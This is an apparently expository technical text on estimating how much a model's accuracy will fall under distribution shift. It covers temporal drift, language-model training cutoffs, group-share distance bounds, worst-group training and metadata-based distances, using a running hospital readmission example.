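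The last year of training data matters as much as the type of model. Convolutional networks trained through 1944 lost an average of 16.7 points on later years, while those trained through 1978 gained 5.3. Of the 21 models of all types trained through 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. The overall decay score obscures this because models with early cutoffs are tested on more future years. The first 31 of the 104 training cutoffs account for just over half of the future cells, and the models trained only on 1905 portraits were no better than guessing. For a model trained on recent data, the bottom rows of the matrix are a better guide than the average of the whole matrix.

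Much of this method comes from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), whose *Wild-Time* benchmark has six prediction tasks with dated records. They trained models on earlier years, tested them on later ones, and reported an average performance drop of about 20%. In their results for standard training, the average drop is smaller, at 11.5 points or about 15% of the original score.

Predicting readmission within 15 days is one task close to the hospitals' own. Accuracy was 73.0% for patients from the training years, 2008 to 2013, and 61.3% for later patients. The source database gives admission dates only as three-year ranges, to protect privacy, so nobody can use it to measure the effect of a one-year gap.

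None of these averages is a good default for a new dataset, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets that showed a substantial and gradual drop and left out two that did not.

### Separating harder data from outdated models

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose several measures that separate the two causes of loss in the invented matrix. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained at time t. The temporal transfer ratio compares it with an up-to-date model on the same period:

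g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ).

Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so cases in which the older model does better count as ties. They build two further measures on the same comparison:

- The temporal adaptation score is the older model's average accuracy over the next n periods divided by the up-to-date models' average accuracy over the same periods.
- The stability horizon is the longest gap at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen threshold.

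The invented model trained through 2021 has an adaptation score of (82 + 76 + 75) / (84 + 80 + 84), or 94%. Its ratios are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.89, so its stability horizon is two years at a threshold of 0.95.

On Yearbook, a model trained around 1970 scored about 99% on its own period but 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was still about 90%, which means up-to-date models averaged only about 86% on those later years. By that reckoning, harder portraits account for roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop and the model's age for 9.

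A third measure, the drift horizon, is less useful. It adds up the differences between a model's accuracy in its training year and in each later year, after subtracting a small tolerance, and records when the total passes a threshold. Because it uses raw accuracy and ignores the direction of change, a year with harder data or even an improvement can trigger it. On satellite images, all six training methods had average drift horizons between 6.0 and 6.7 years, which Iovine and colleagues read as a common limit to adaptation. But they could follow each model for only six years and entered a 7 whenever the total did not pass the threshold. For the one method whose yearly values they list, eight of the ten values are 7s, so the apparent limit mostly reflects how many years of data they had.

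A gap in years can plausibly predict how outdated a model is, but it has less to do with how hard a particular year will be. The hospitals could therefore fit the loss relative to an up-to-date model against the gap, and treat difficulty as variation from year to year. Their forecast for 2027 has to include both, because a hard year lowers accuracy even for a newly trained model. If they only want to know whether retraining would help, the fitted loss is enough.

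### Extrapolating beyond the longest observed gap

The three-year gap to 2027 is within the range that the hospitals have observed. But a team with three years of records and a ten-year deployment has to assume a form for the drift, and short records are rarely enough to determine which form is right.

Luu and colleagues found that most of the declines they measured were roughly linear. A decline in accuracy cannot stay linear forever, because accuracy tends to level off near the rate of guessing, as it does at the longest gaps on Yearbook. In the following made-up example, the true loss after g years is 10(1 − e^(−g/5)) points, which levels off at 10. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to the first three years.

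| Loss in points | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Fitted line | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

In the first three years, the line's predictions never differ from the true loss by more than a quarter of a point. With 10,000 discharges and an error rate of 20%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is 0.4 points, so the analyst could not tell the two apart. At ten years, the line predicts nearly twice the true loss. Overestimating the loss is the safer mistake here, but if the loss accelerated, the line would underestimate it.

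Abrupt drift is harder to handle because it depends little on the length of the gap. One of the datasets that Yao and colleagues left out of Wild-Time covers how strongly candidate drugs bind to their targets. The correlation between predicted and true binding strengths was 0.72 when training and test records came from the same mix of years, but 0.36 when the model trained on 2013 to 2016 and predicted 2017 to 2020. Most of the drop came at once, in 2017.

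A high correlation with the gap does not rule out a jump like this. If models from four earlier years all lose the same amount on the fifth year's data, r is still 0.71. For such data, a better distance is the number of known changes between two dates, such as new software or a revised definition. Extrapolation then depends on finding out what will change before 2027. The hospitals' staff may know this, but it cannot be learned from the old records.

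Seasonal drift repeats each year, so readmissions in January may resemble those of the previous January more than those of July. If two calendar months are m months apart, ignoring the year, they are min(m, 12 − m) months apart in the seasonal cycle. The distance should include this number as well as the gap in years. Separating season from trend requires more than one year of records.

The other dataset left out of Wild-Time shows that a change of season can have little effect on accuracy. It contains weather measurements from a single year, and the task is to predict the level of precipitation. Training on October to April and testing on May to August gave 46.1% accuracy, compared with 47.6% when the months were mixed.

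Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on web text from one year at a time and tested each on every other year. They subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year, which again removes differences in difficulty between years. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap and was larger when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. Including results from newer models tested on older text would therefore likely make a team underestimate the loss on future text, so it should leave them out when estimating how much loss a gap adds.

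Another approach is to forecast a model's score directly from its past scores. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open language models on 12 dated datasets. Using the latest year's score as the forecast cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years, which also supports giving older results less weight when setting margins. With monthly scores the reduction was about a fifth, and all the forecasting methods they tried, including simple linear extrapolation, did better still. However, these methods predicted only the next month or year. Errors grew steadily as the latest available score got older, so the advantage may be much smaller three years ahead.

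### Language models and their training cutoffs

For a language model, the gap normally starts at the training cutoff, the date of its latest training text. The published cutoff is not always reliable. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers state a cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and a model may know of events up to a few months later. The release date is a safe upper limit on how recent the model's knowledge can be, unless the developer later adds information through the model's standing instructions.

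A model may not have a single cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models on dated events and often finds two. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer, Anthropic, stated a cutoff of January 2025, the model itself gave April 2024, and the benchmark estimated two cutoffs, February 2023 and December 2024. Another way to estimate a cutoff is from the verb tenses a model associates with different years. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), these estimates matched training cutoffs well.

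For factual recall, whether the material is newer than the model's training cutoff matters more than how many years separate the two. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then fell for 2023 to 2025, around the models' cutoffs. A line fitted to the earlier years would have predicted almost no loss, so a distance for this task should include whether the material is newer than the cutoff. A newer model may not hold up longer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, cites earlier tests in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on material from after their release.

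Dates have predicted accuracy poorly when the task depends more on reasoning. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated material and found that both did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations in more recent papers.

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from an online forum. Six of the nine did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, so scores did not fall steadily with date. All nine did worse, by 6 to 24 points, on the 56 puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards than on those from 2020 or earlier. With so few puzzles, only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error. Two of those were for models that may have trained on some of the newest puzzles, since their stated cutoff was June 2026. The third, an 18-point drop for Claude Sonnet 5, could mean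 that the model had seen the older puzzles in training or that the newer ones were harder.

Whether a decline appears can also depend on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) used questions that a language model had written from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months. Accuracy on these questions did not fall after the cutoffs of the eight models tested, but accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers did. A team that borrows a rate of decline from a published benchmark therefore needs to check that its own task requires the same kind of answer and covers the same dates and subject.

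## Measuring distance when deployment mixes groups already seen

Two environments can contain the same kinds of patient and differ only in the proportions. If every deployment group also occurs in training, a team that knows the new shares can compute a distance using only the shares. Suppose the hospitals group patients by ward. In the training records, 50% of patients come from surgical wards, 30% from general medical wards and 20% from cardiac wards. The fifth hospital's bed plan implies shares of 20% surgical, 30% general medical and 50% cardiac.

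### The group-share bound

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, state the assumption precisely. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of group k in training and deployment, and let Π_k be the distribution of inputs and labels inside the group. The training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are then

P = Σ p_k Π_k and Q = Σ q_k Π_k,

with the same Π_k in both. Their example is a study of a city's students in which some schools are more willing to take part than others, but the researchers sample at random within each school.

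For any event A,

Q(A) − P(A) = Σ (q_k − p_k) Π_k(A).

Each Π_k(A) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if the event is certain in every group that gained share and impossible in every group that lost share. It then equals the total gain, which is half the summed absolute differences because gains and losses balance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit, so

TV(P, Q) ≤ ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|.

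For the three wards, this is ½(0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30. If the ward is one of the model's inputs, the total variation distance is exactly 0.30, because the probability of the event "the patient comes from a cardiac ward" rises by 0.30. If it isn't, the distance may be smaller, because shifting share between two wards with identical patients and outcomes wouldn't change the distribution.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, subtract the same quantity from 1 to score how similar two datasets are in age, gender or race. Ecologists use this score, the Renkonen index, to compare the species at two sites.

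Groups may also change inside. Write Π′_k for the distribution inside group k in deployment, and go from P to Q in two steps, first changing the shares and then replacing each Π_k with Π′_k. The total distance is at most the sum of the two steps:

TV(P, Q) ≤ ½ Σ |p_k − q_k| + Σ q_k TV(Π_k, Π′_k).

*Faster and Sample Near-Optimal Algorithms for Proper Learning Mixtures of Gaussians* (2013) gives a version of this bound for mixtures of two bell curves, but the argument works for groups of any shape. If the distribution within every ward changed by 0.05, the bound would rise from 0.30 to 0.35. Group shares supply only the first term of the bound. Versions A and B of the fifth hospital have identical shares, so the whole distance of 0.2 between them comes from the second term, which measures change within wards.

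### Why group accuracies give a better forecast

By the loss bound, a distance of 0.30 allows accuracy to fall by up to 30 points. Suppose the hospitals also know that the model is right for 95% of surgical patients, 90% of general medical patients and 80% of cardiac patients. If the groups are stable inside, they can calculate its overall accuracy directly:

- Training: 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 90.5%
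- Deployment: 0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 86%

The drop is only 4.5 points. The bound is much larger because it allows for a model that is always right about surgical patients and always wrong about cardiac ones. The distance also doesn't show whether accuracy will rise or fall. If the shares moved the other way, accuracy would rise by 4.5 points and the distance would still be 0.30.

A hospital that can forecast how much the mix of wards will change, but not which wards will grow, can still tighten the bound. Accuracy changes by at most the group-share distance times the gap between the best and worst group accuracies, which here is 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points. The example reaches this limit because all the share that moved went from the most accurate group to the least accurate.

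The forecast is less precise than the original score when it gives more weight to a rare group. With 1,000 test patients in the training proportions, the standard error is 0.9 points for the original mix and 1.5 for the new one, because the 200 cardiac patients now make up half the forecast's weight.

Group accuracies are unavailable if nobody has trained the model yet, if a supplier reports only an overall score, or if the test records do not include the group. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had photographs of facial expressions without group labels, so they used a second model to guess each person's age, gender and race. That model's categories combine into 126 groups. They point out that scoring each group separately can often avoid the problem of a changed mix, but becomes impractical when there are many groups. If 10,000 test photographs were spread evenly across the 126 groups, each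 group would have about 79, and an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points.

That is too imprecise to judge any one group but precise enough for an overall forecast, because the errors largely cancel in the average. If the new shares were also roughly even, the forecast's standard error would be 0.4 points. Bhattacharyya and Barber make a similar point about prediction intervals. Guaranteeing coverage within every group requires fairly large groups, but guaranteeing it for the whole mixture can work with small groups if there are many of them.

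Small groups are a bigger problem for the distance itself, because chance differences inflate it. Two random samples of 1,000 people from the same population, divided into 126 equal groups, would be about 0.20 apart on average. With the three wards, the figure would be about 0.02.

### Worst-group training when future shares are unknown

If the fifth hospital had no bed plan, the group accuracies would still give a range for overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it would be between 80% and 95% for any mix of the three wards. It would be 80% only if every case came from the group with the lowest accuracy.

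Worst-group training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), tries to improve performance on the worst-performing group. It minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss. It needs group labels in the training data but no forecast of each group's share of the deployment data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested worst-group training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Worst-group training at first gave the same 41.1%, because a large network can fit every training photograph, so by the end of training no group had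 a high loss left to reduce.

The researchers then put a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the network from fitting all the training photographs. With this penalty, ordinary training's accuracy on the rare group fell to 40.4% on the training photographs. Worst-group training achieved 93.4% accuracy on its worst group in training and 86.7% in testing, with an average test accuracy of 93.5%. Losing 1.3 points of average accuracy to gain 46 points in the worst group is worthwhile if that group might become common.

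The protection covers only mixtures of the training groups. It does not cover groups absent from training or groups that change inside.

### How often groups change inside

Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark to find out what kinds of shift occur in real tabular data. They first compared demographic groups in five widely used datasets by training a model on the largest group, such as white men, and testing it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model's error was only slightly higher than that of the best model for the smallest group, so the relation between inputs and labels was largely the same in both groups.

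The main benchmark has seven settings built from US census records, traffic accidents and taxi journeys, with 169 pairs of training and target environments. Most pairs are two US states, and a few are two cities or two years. The researchers used DISDE to split each drop in accuracy by cause. Conditional shift, a change in how the label relates to the features, accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. This figure covers only large drops, so it does not show how often that relation changes when accuracy barely moves.

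Changes in the mix of inputs were prominent only in comparisons across years. A model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on New York's 2010 records, lost 6.4 points on the 2017 records. Conditional shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, accounted for only 13% of that loss. This result covers one task in one state, but it suggests that group shares may be more useful for comparing years than places.

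Liu and colleagues also constructed a case that satisfies the group-share assumption. Both datasets came from California, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Younger people, with a cutoff at age 25, made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the target data, so the group-share distance is 0.60. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and DISDE attributed none of the drop to conditional shift.

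For the same income task, they list the shares of white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women in seven places. The table compares six of these places with California, using distances calculated from those shares.

| Compared with California | Group-share distance | Difference in share earning $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| New York | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Massachusetts | 0.20 | 0.06 |
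| South Dakota | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Nebraska | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Montana | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Puerto Rico is the closest to California in group shares and the furthest in incomes. If the distribution within each of the four groups had been the same in both places, no event could have differed in probability by more than 0.05, yet the share of people earning $50,000 or less differed by 0.31. By the two-term bound, the average distance within groups must be at least 0.26. A model trained in California lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and DISDE attributed 89% of the loss to conditional shift. For the other five states, the difference in incomes is smaller than the group-share distance, so these figures alone can't show whether the distributions within groups also differed.

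*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Conditional shifts were still the most prevalent.

The hospitals can check their own groups similarly. For each pair of past environments, they can forecast accuracy from the old group accuracies and the new group shares, then compare the forecast with the measured accuracy. If the forecast is 86% and the measured accuracy is 81%, the 5-point gap comes from changes within the groups, apart from sampling error. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) uses a similar sequence for credit-scoring models. It tests whether a change in composition explains a fall in performance, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself.

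### What performance drops go with in TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 training methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They also describe training and test data as mixtures of groups, which they call domains, but none of their test domains appear in training. For example, one task trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with them. When all the deployment groups are new, as in these tasks, the group-share distance is always 1, so it cannot help predict the accuracy drop, which ranges from 1.25 to 34.5 points for a well-tuned standard model.

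The drop correlated with the change in how common each label was (0.71). The four tasks where this change was largest also had the four largest drops, all above 11 points. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measures of covariate shift or conditional shift.

This is consistent with WhyShift. A label's frequency can change because the mix of inputs changed, the relation between inputs and label changed, or both, and in Puerto Rico a large change in label frequency came with a large conditional shift. The correlation rests on only 15 tasks, which the researchers selected because standard models lost accuracy on them. Even so, a reliable forecast of the fifth hospital's readmission rate would probably be worth including in the distance. The difference between two environments' readmission rates is a lower bound on their total variation distance, because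 readmission is an event.

Both benchmarks tested worst-group training and related methods. In TableShift, these methods narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on the training domains rather than raising it on the new ones. Wang and colleagues found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. These results don't refute Sagawa and colleagues, because the shifts fell outside what the method protects against. TableShift's test domains were new, and in most of WhyShift's pairs, the training groups were the two sexes but the shift was between states. Still, the results are a reason not to expect worst-group training on familiar groups to protect a model at an unfamiliar site.

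### Coarse labels that hide subgroups

Suppose the fifth hospital's plan distinguishes only general wards from specialist wards, and specialist wards include both surgical and cardiac patients. Specialist patients make up 70% of both the training records and the new hospital's patients. The group-share distance falls from 0.30 to 0. A forecast from the two group accuracies would be 90.5%, the same as in training, but the true accuracy is still 86%.

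The missing distance is within the specialist group. Surgical patients go from five-sevenths of that group to two-sevenths, a distance of 3/7, and multiplying by the group's 0.7 share gives 0.30. Merging groups can never increase the distance, a property called information monotonicity, which *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) proves for total variation distance in general. A small distance measured on coarse groups is therefore weak evidence that two environments are alike, while a large one shows that their mixes differ, unless it is due to sampling error.

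Sometimes the important subgroup cuts across all the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues suspected that language explained part of the drop in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, so they added each person's English ability from the census records. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what had looked like a change within the race and sex groups was apparently a change in the share of English speakers. Adding the same field brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a subgroup that matters for one deployment may not matter for another.

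Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, searches for such subgroups without needing candidates in advance. In their example, a readmission model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. That 2-point difference could be a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients. An expert first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable loss. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup above that size exceeds the tolerance, once for the change in the inputs and once for the change in the relation between inputs and labels. Because it averages the loss within each subgroup, other patients' results don't dilute a large drop in a small subgroup.

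Like DISDE, SHIFT needs labels from both environments, so the hospitals can run it only on past hospital-years. It can find only subgroups defined by the recorded inputs, so it would have missed subgroups defined by language in the original census data. If it finds a subgroup, the hospitals can add it to their list and ask the fifth hospital for the subgroup's expected share.

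## Measuring distance to places, groups and tasks never seen

Group shares don't help when every deployment group is new, because the label "hospital 5" is no nearer to "hospital 4" than to "hospital 1". To compute a useful distance, a team must first describe the new environment in terms that also apply to the old ones.

### Coordinates, networks and attributes

Coordinates are the easiest description of a place to get. Distance in kilometres works well for things that change gradually across a region, such as weather, and map-makers can test it by predicting for regions they held out of training. It works less well for hospitals, since two in the same city can treat very different patients.

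A network instead lists which environments are related. Yao and colleagues use networks in D3G, the method described earlier, which weights the predictors of past environments by closeness in metadata. To predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, they treat each protein as an environment and link proteins known to interact. Their network has 1,310 proteins and 9,172 links, so about 1% of pairs are linked. For temperature forecasts, they link US states that share a border. Such a network treats all unlinked pairs as equally unrelated. Florida borders only Georgia and Alabama, so it has no link to any of the 24 northern states used for training in one experiment. Counting the borders crossed to get from one state to another would give a finer measure of distance.

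A vector of attributes describes each environment by several fields at once. Labiadh, Obrecht and colleagues (2021), in *A microservice-based framework for exploring data selection in cross-building knowledge transfer*, described 20 British homes by their number of occupants, construction period, number of appliances, house type and size. They then trained an electricity forecast on each of 19 homes and tested it on the others. (One home had too little data.)

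Homes 8 and 17 had the most similar descriptions, differing by one bedroom. When the researchers sorted the homes into two groups by how well forecasts transferred, this pair stayed together, as did two other pairs with similar descriptions. This is weak evidence that similar descriptions predict similar transfer, because random groups of the same sizes would keep all three pairs together about 11% of the time. Home 15 had an unusual description, and forecasts transferred badly both to and from it. But homes 2, 5, 6 and 19 also fell outside the main cluster of similar descriptions, and forecasts transferred well between each of them and some other homes.

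### Scaling and weighting the attributes

Attributes come in different units, and the choice of units can change which environment is nearest. Suppose hospital 5 will have 400 beds and 20% of its patients will be over 80. Across all five hospitals, the number of beds has a range of 800 and the share of patients over 80 has a range of 20 percentage points.

| Hospital | Beds | Patients over 80 | Unscaled distance to hospital 5 | Scaled distance to hospital 5 |
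|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 8% | 23 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 600 | 19% | 200 | 0.25 |

Both columns show the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but in the last one each difference is first divided by the attribute's range. This scaling stops bed numbers from dominating the distance, and the hospital that looks nearest changes from hospital 1 to hospital 2.

Dividing by the range makes the result depend on which environments are in the comparison. If adding a very large hospital increased the range to 4,000 beds, the scaled difference in beds between hospitals 2 and 5 would shrink from 0.25 to 0.05, although neither hospital had changed. Fixing the ranges in advance is safer.

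Labiadh and colleagues used one-hot coding, the usual method for categories, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Two homes of different types then differ in two columns, which adds 2 to the squared distance. The homes in their study had one to four occupants, so on a scale from 0 to 1, one extra occupant adds only (1/3)², or 0.11. A different house type therefore counts 18 times as much as an extra occupant, probably unintentionally. Halving each category's contribution to the squared distance makes a change of category count as much as a number moving across its full range.

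A team can also set the weights openly:

ρ(m, m′)² = Σ w_k (m_k − m′_k)²,

where m_k is the scaled value of attribute k and w_k is its weight. Beds and annual admissions both measure size, for example, so they might get half a weight each. Population characteristics such as the age mix can go in too, although known differences in them can also bound part of the shift directly. Fitting the weights to past performance drops takes many environments. Four hospitals give only 12 ways to train on one and test on another, which is too few to fit weights for ten attributes with any confidence.

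### Shared context in MetaShift

Where each record carries several tags, the overlap between tags can supply the distance. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, used this idea to build 12,868 sets of photographs, each showing one kind of object in one context, such as cats with sinks. Volunteers or paid annotators need not judge how similar two contexts are, because the calculation uses only the existing tags:

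1. For each kind of object, collect the photographs that carry each tag, and drop sets with fewer than 25 photographs.
2. Link two sets X and Y by their overlap, |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|), and drop links weaker than 0.1. If 100 cat photographs contain a sink, 40 contain a faucet and 30 contain both, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75.
3. Place each set at a point in space so that strongly linked sets lie close together, and measure the straight-line distance between points. Two sets with no photographs in common can still be close if both overlap with a third.

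Liang and Zou then trained models to tell two kinds of object apart. In one task, the models learned to tell cats from dogs and were tested on dogs on shelves. Liang and Zou kept the training photographs of cats the same and took those of dogs from contexts at four distances, ranging from cabinets and beds (0.44) to boats and surfboards (1.43). The results for standard training follow, with the distance in brackets.

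| Test photographs | Nearest training set | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on shelves | 84.4% (0.44) | 60.5% (0.71) | 35.7% (1.12) | 24.0% (1.43) |
| Trucks with airplanes | 95.0% (0.81) | 86.3% (1.20) | 70.2% (1.42) | 60.9% (1.52) |
| Horses in barns | 96.4% (0.44) | 82.1% (0.63) | 79.3% (0.89) | 72.9% (1.44) |
| Cups with coffee | 88.8% (0.16) | 76.8% (0.47) | 40.1% (1.03) | 27.6% (1.31) |

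Accuracy fell with every increase in distance in all four tasks, but the same distance could correspond to very different accuracies. At a distance of about 1.43, accuracy was 24% for dogs but more than 70% for trucks and horses. One likely reason is that the distance compares only the dog photographs with each other. All the training cats were on sofas and beds, so a model that had seen dogs only near boats could have learned that indoor animals are cats. A team that uses a distance like this has to estimate separately for each task how much accuracy falls at a given distance.

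It also needs tagged records from the deployment environment, and a hospital that has not opened has none. The nearest equivalent might be the share of local clinics that will refer patients to both hospitals.

### How D3G combines past environments

Applied to the readmission model, D3G would work like this:

1. Train one network whose early layers, e, turn a patient's record x into features. All hospitals share these layers, but each training hospital d has its own final layer, or head, h_d. Its prediction is f_d(x) = h_d(e(x)).
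2. Compute a fixed similarity between each pair of hospitals directly from the metadata, such as 1 for hospitals in the same district and 0 for others.
3. Pass each hospital's metadata through a second, small network, and compare the outputs for each pair. This gives a learned similarity.
4. Blend the two, with a number β between 0 and 1: a = β × fixed + (1 − β) × learned.
5. During training, also predict each patient's outcome from the other hospitals' heads, weighted by similarity, and penalise the error. This treats each hospital in turn as if it were new, which gives the second network a reason to learn which metadata matter.
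6. For the new hospital t, predict the weighted average Σ a_dt f_d(x) / Σ a_dt.

With β = 0.5 and some invented similarities, the prediction for one patient at hospital 5 might come out as follows.

| Training hospital | Fixed similarity | Learned similarity | Blend | Predicted risk of readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% |
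| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40% |

The weighted average is 21%, while a plain average of the four heads would be 25%.

The theory behind D3G assumes that the heads of any two environments i and j differ by at most a constant G times their metadata distance:

‖h_i − h_j‖∞ ≤ G · ‖Z_i − Z_j‖.

The left side is the largest difference between the two heads' predictions for the same features, and Z is the vector that the second network computes from an environment's metadata. The assumption concerns only how labels depend on inputs, so two hospitals with similar metadata can have very different mixes of patients. Like the earlier inequality for whole distributions, the assumption fails for versions A and B of the fifth hospital.

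### The cost of many metadata dimensions

Describing an environment in more detail seems as if it should always help, but every added attribute makes it harder to find a past environment that is close on all of them. Yao and colleagues prove a bound that shows the trade-off. Suppose there are N training environments with n records each, spread evenly over r metadata dimensions that each run from 0 to 1. To predict for a new environment, average the heads of all training environments within a distance B of it. Up to constant factors, the expected loss then exceeds that of the new environment's true prediction function by at most

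B + √( (C/n) / (N·B^r) ),

where C measures how complicated the heads are. A larger B brings in environments that are less alike, which raises the first term. A smaller B leaves fewer heads to average, which raises the second. The best choice makes the two roughly equal, so that B^(r+2) is about C/(nN). With C set to 1, the best attainable error is then about

(nN)^(−1/(r+2)).

The table applies this to 100 environments with 10,000 records each. Because the bound omits constant factors, the errors are useful only for comparing rows. The second column shows how many of the 100 environments would lie within 0.1 of the new environment on every attribute, if the new one is not near the edge of the range.

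| Metadata dimensions | Expected close environments | Best error by the bound | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 2 | 4 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.32 | 4,096 times |

The real position is probably worse, because the proof also includes a term for the chance that no training environment lies within B, which would leave D3G with nothing to average. Yao and colleagues limit this term to a multiple of 1/(N·B^r), which does not shrink as n grows, but they leave it out of the final bound. Restoring it makes the best guaranteed error about N^(−1/(r+2)), which for 100 environments is 0.46 with four dimensions and 0.68 with ten. This estimate is too pessimistic for one dimension, where a close neighbour almost certainly exists. With ten dimensions, a close neighbour almost never exists, and collecting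 more records at the old hospitals would not create one. In a synthetic test with 15 environments, D3G did well on most of the new ones but failed on those with no training environment nearby.

The effective number of dimensions depends on how the attributes vary together. Twenty fields that all rise with a hospital's size behave more like one dimension than twenty. The four hospitals are probably enough to support one or two dimensions that vary independently.

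### Fixed and learned similarities

Yao and colleagues compared D3G with more than 20 other methods and gave all of them the same metadata as extra inputs. In the six comparisons with real data, D3G beat the best competitor by 4% to 10%. These gains average about 6%, well below the 10.6% they report. To find out where the gain came from, they removed the fixed similarities, the learned ones or both. Without either, D3G gives every head equal weight.

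| Similarities used | FMoW-Asia | FMoW-WILDS | Drug binding, larger set | Drug binding, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.93 | 35.32 | 76.17 | 73.38 |
| Fixed only | 27.43 | 39.37 | 77.66 | 76.59 |
| Learned only | 21.18 | 36.41 | 77.09 | 75.57 |
| Both | 28.12 | 39.47 | 78.67 | 77.24 |

The two FMoW columns give the percentage accuracy in the worst test region for a model that identifies buildings and land use in satellite images. The drug-binding columns give AUC, in percent.

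Learned similarities alone did better than no similarities in three of the four columns of Yao and colleagues' results, but almost 6 points worse on FMoW-Asia. They conclude that similarities are hard to learn without a fixed starting point. A shortage of training environments would explain the bad result. FMoW-Asia has only eight training countries, which make 28 pairs, while the drug-binding sets have 92 and 73 training proteins, which make thousands. Four hospitals would provide even fewer pairs, only six.

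Fixed similarities helped in every column, and on FMoW-WILDS they accounted for nearly all of the gain. On FMoW-Asia they added only half a point, about as much as the results varied between runs. Some of D3G's advantage also comes from having separate heads. On drug binding in the larger set, weighting the heads equally was enough to beat the best competitor, which scored 75.42.

When Yao and colleagues replaced the metadata with similarities computed from the training and test data, performance fell by 1 to 2 points in all four columns. This result is encouraging for metadata distances because the computed similarities used information that a team would not have before deployment.

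Turkey, a single example that the researchers picked out, shows what learned similarities can add to fixed ones. The fixed similarities link Turkey to Syria and Saudi Arabia, which are in the same part of Asia. But apartment blocks in Turkey look more European, and the learned similarities weakened both links. FMoW-Asia contains no European countries, so D3G could weaken these links but had no European country to link Turkey to instead.

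### Distance to the nearest training task

A new task can also count as an environment. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to control teams of agents, such as warehouse robots, from recordings of earlier runs. They then tested the models on tasks that differed in, for example, the number of robots or shelves.

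Their bound concerns regret, which is the score of the best possible policy on the new task minus the score of the trained one:

regret ≤ ε + 2L · (distance to the nearest training task).

Here ε is the largest regret on any training task, and L limits how much any policy's score can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 appears because two policies can each lose up to L times the distance when they switch tasks. The best policy for the new task can lose that much when it runs on the nearest training task. The trained policy scores at most ε lower there, and can lose up to L times the distance when it runs on the new task. If ε is 0.05, L is 0.4 and the distance is 0.2, the regret is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.21.

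The distance in the bound depends on the exact rewards and dynamics of both tasks, which nobody knows in advance. Hidaoui and colleagues therefore describe each task by two numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1, such as the numbers of shelves and robots in the warehouse or of allies and enemies in a battle game. Proxy coverage is 1 minus the distance from a new task to the nearest training task.

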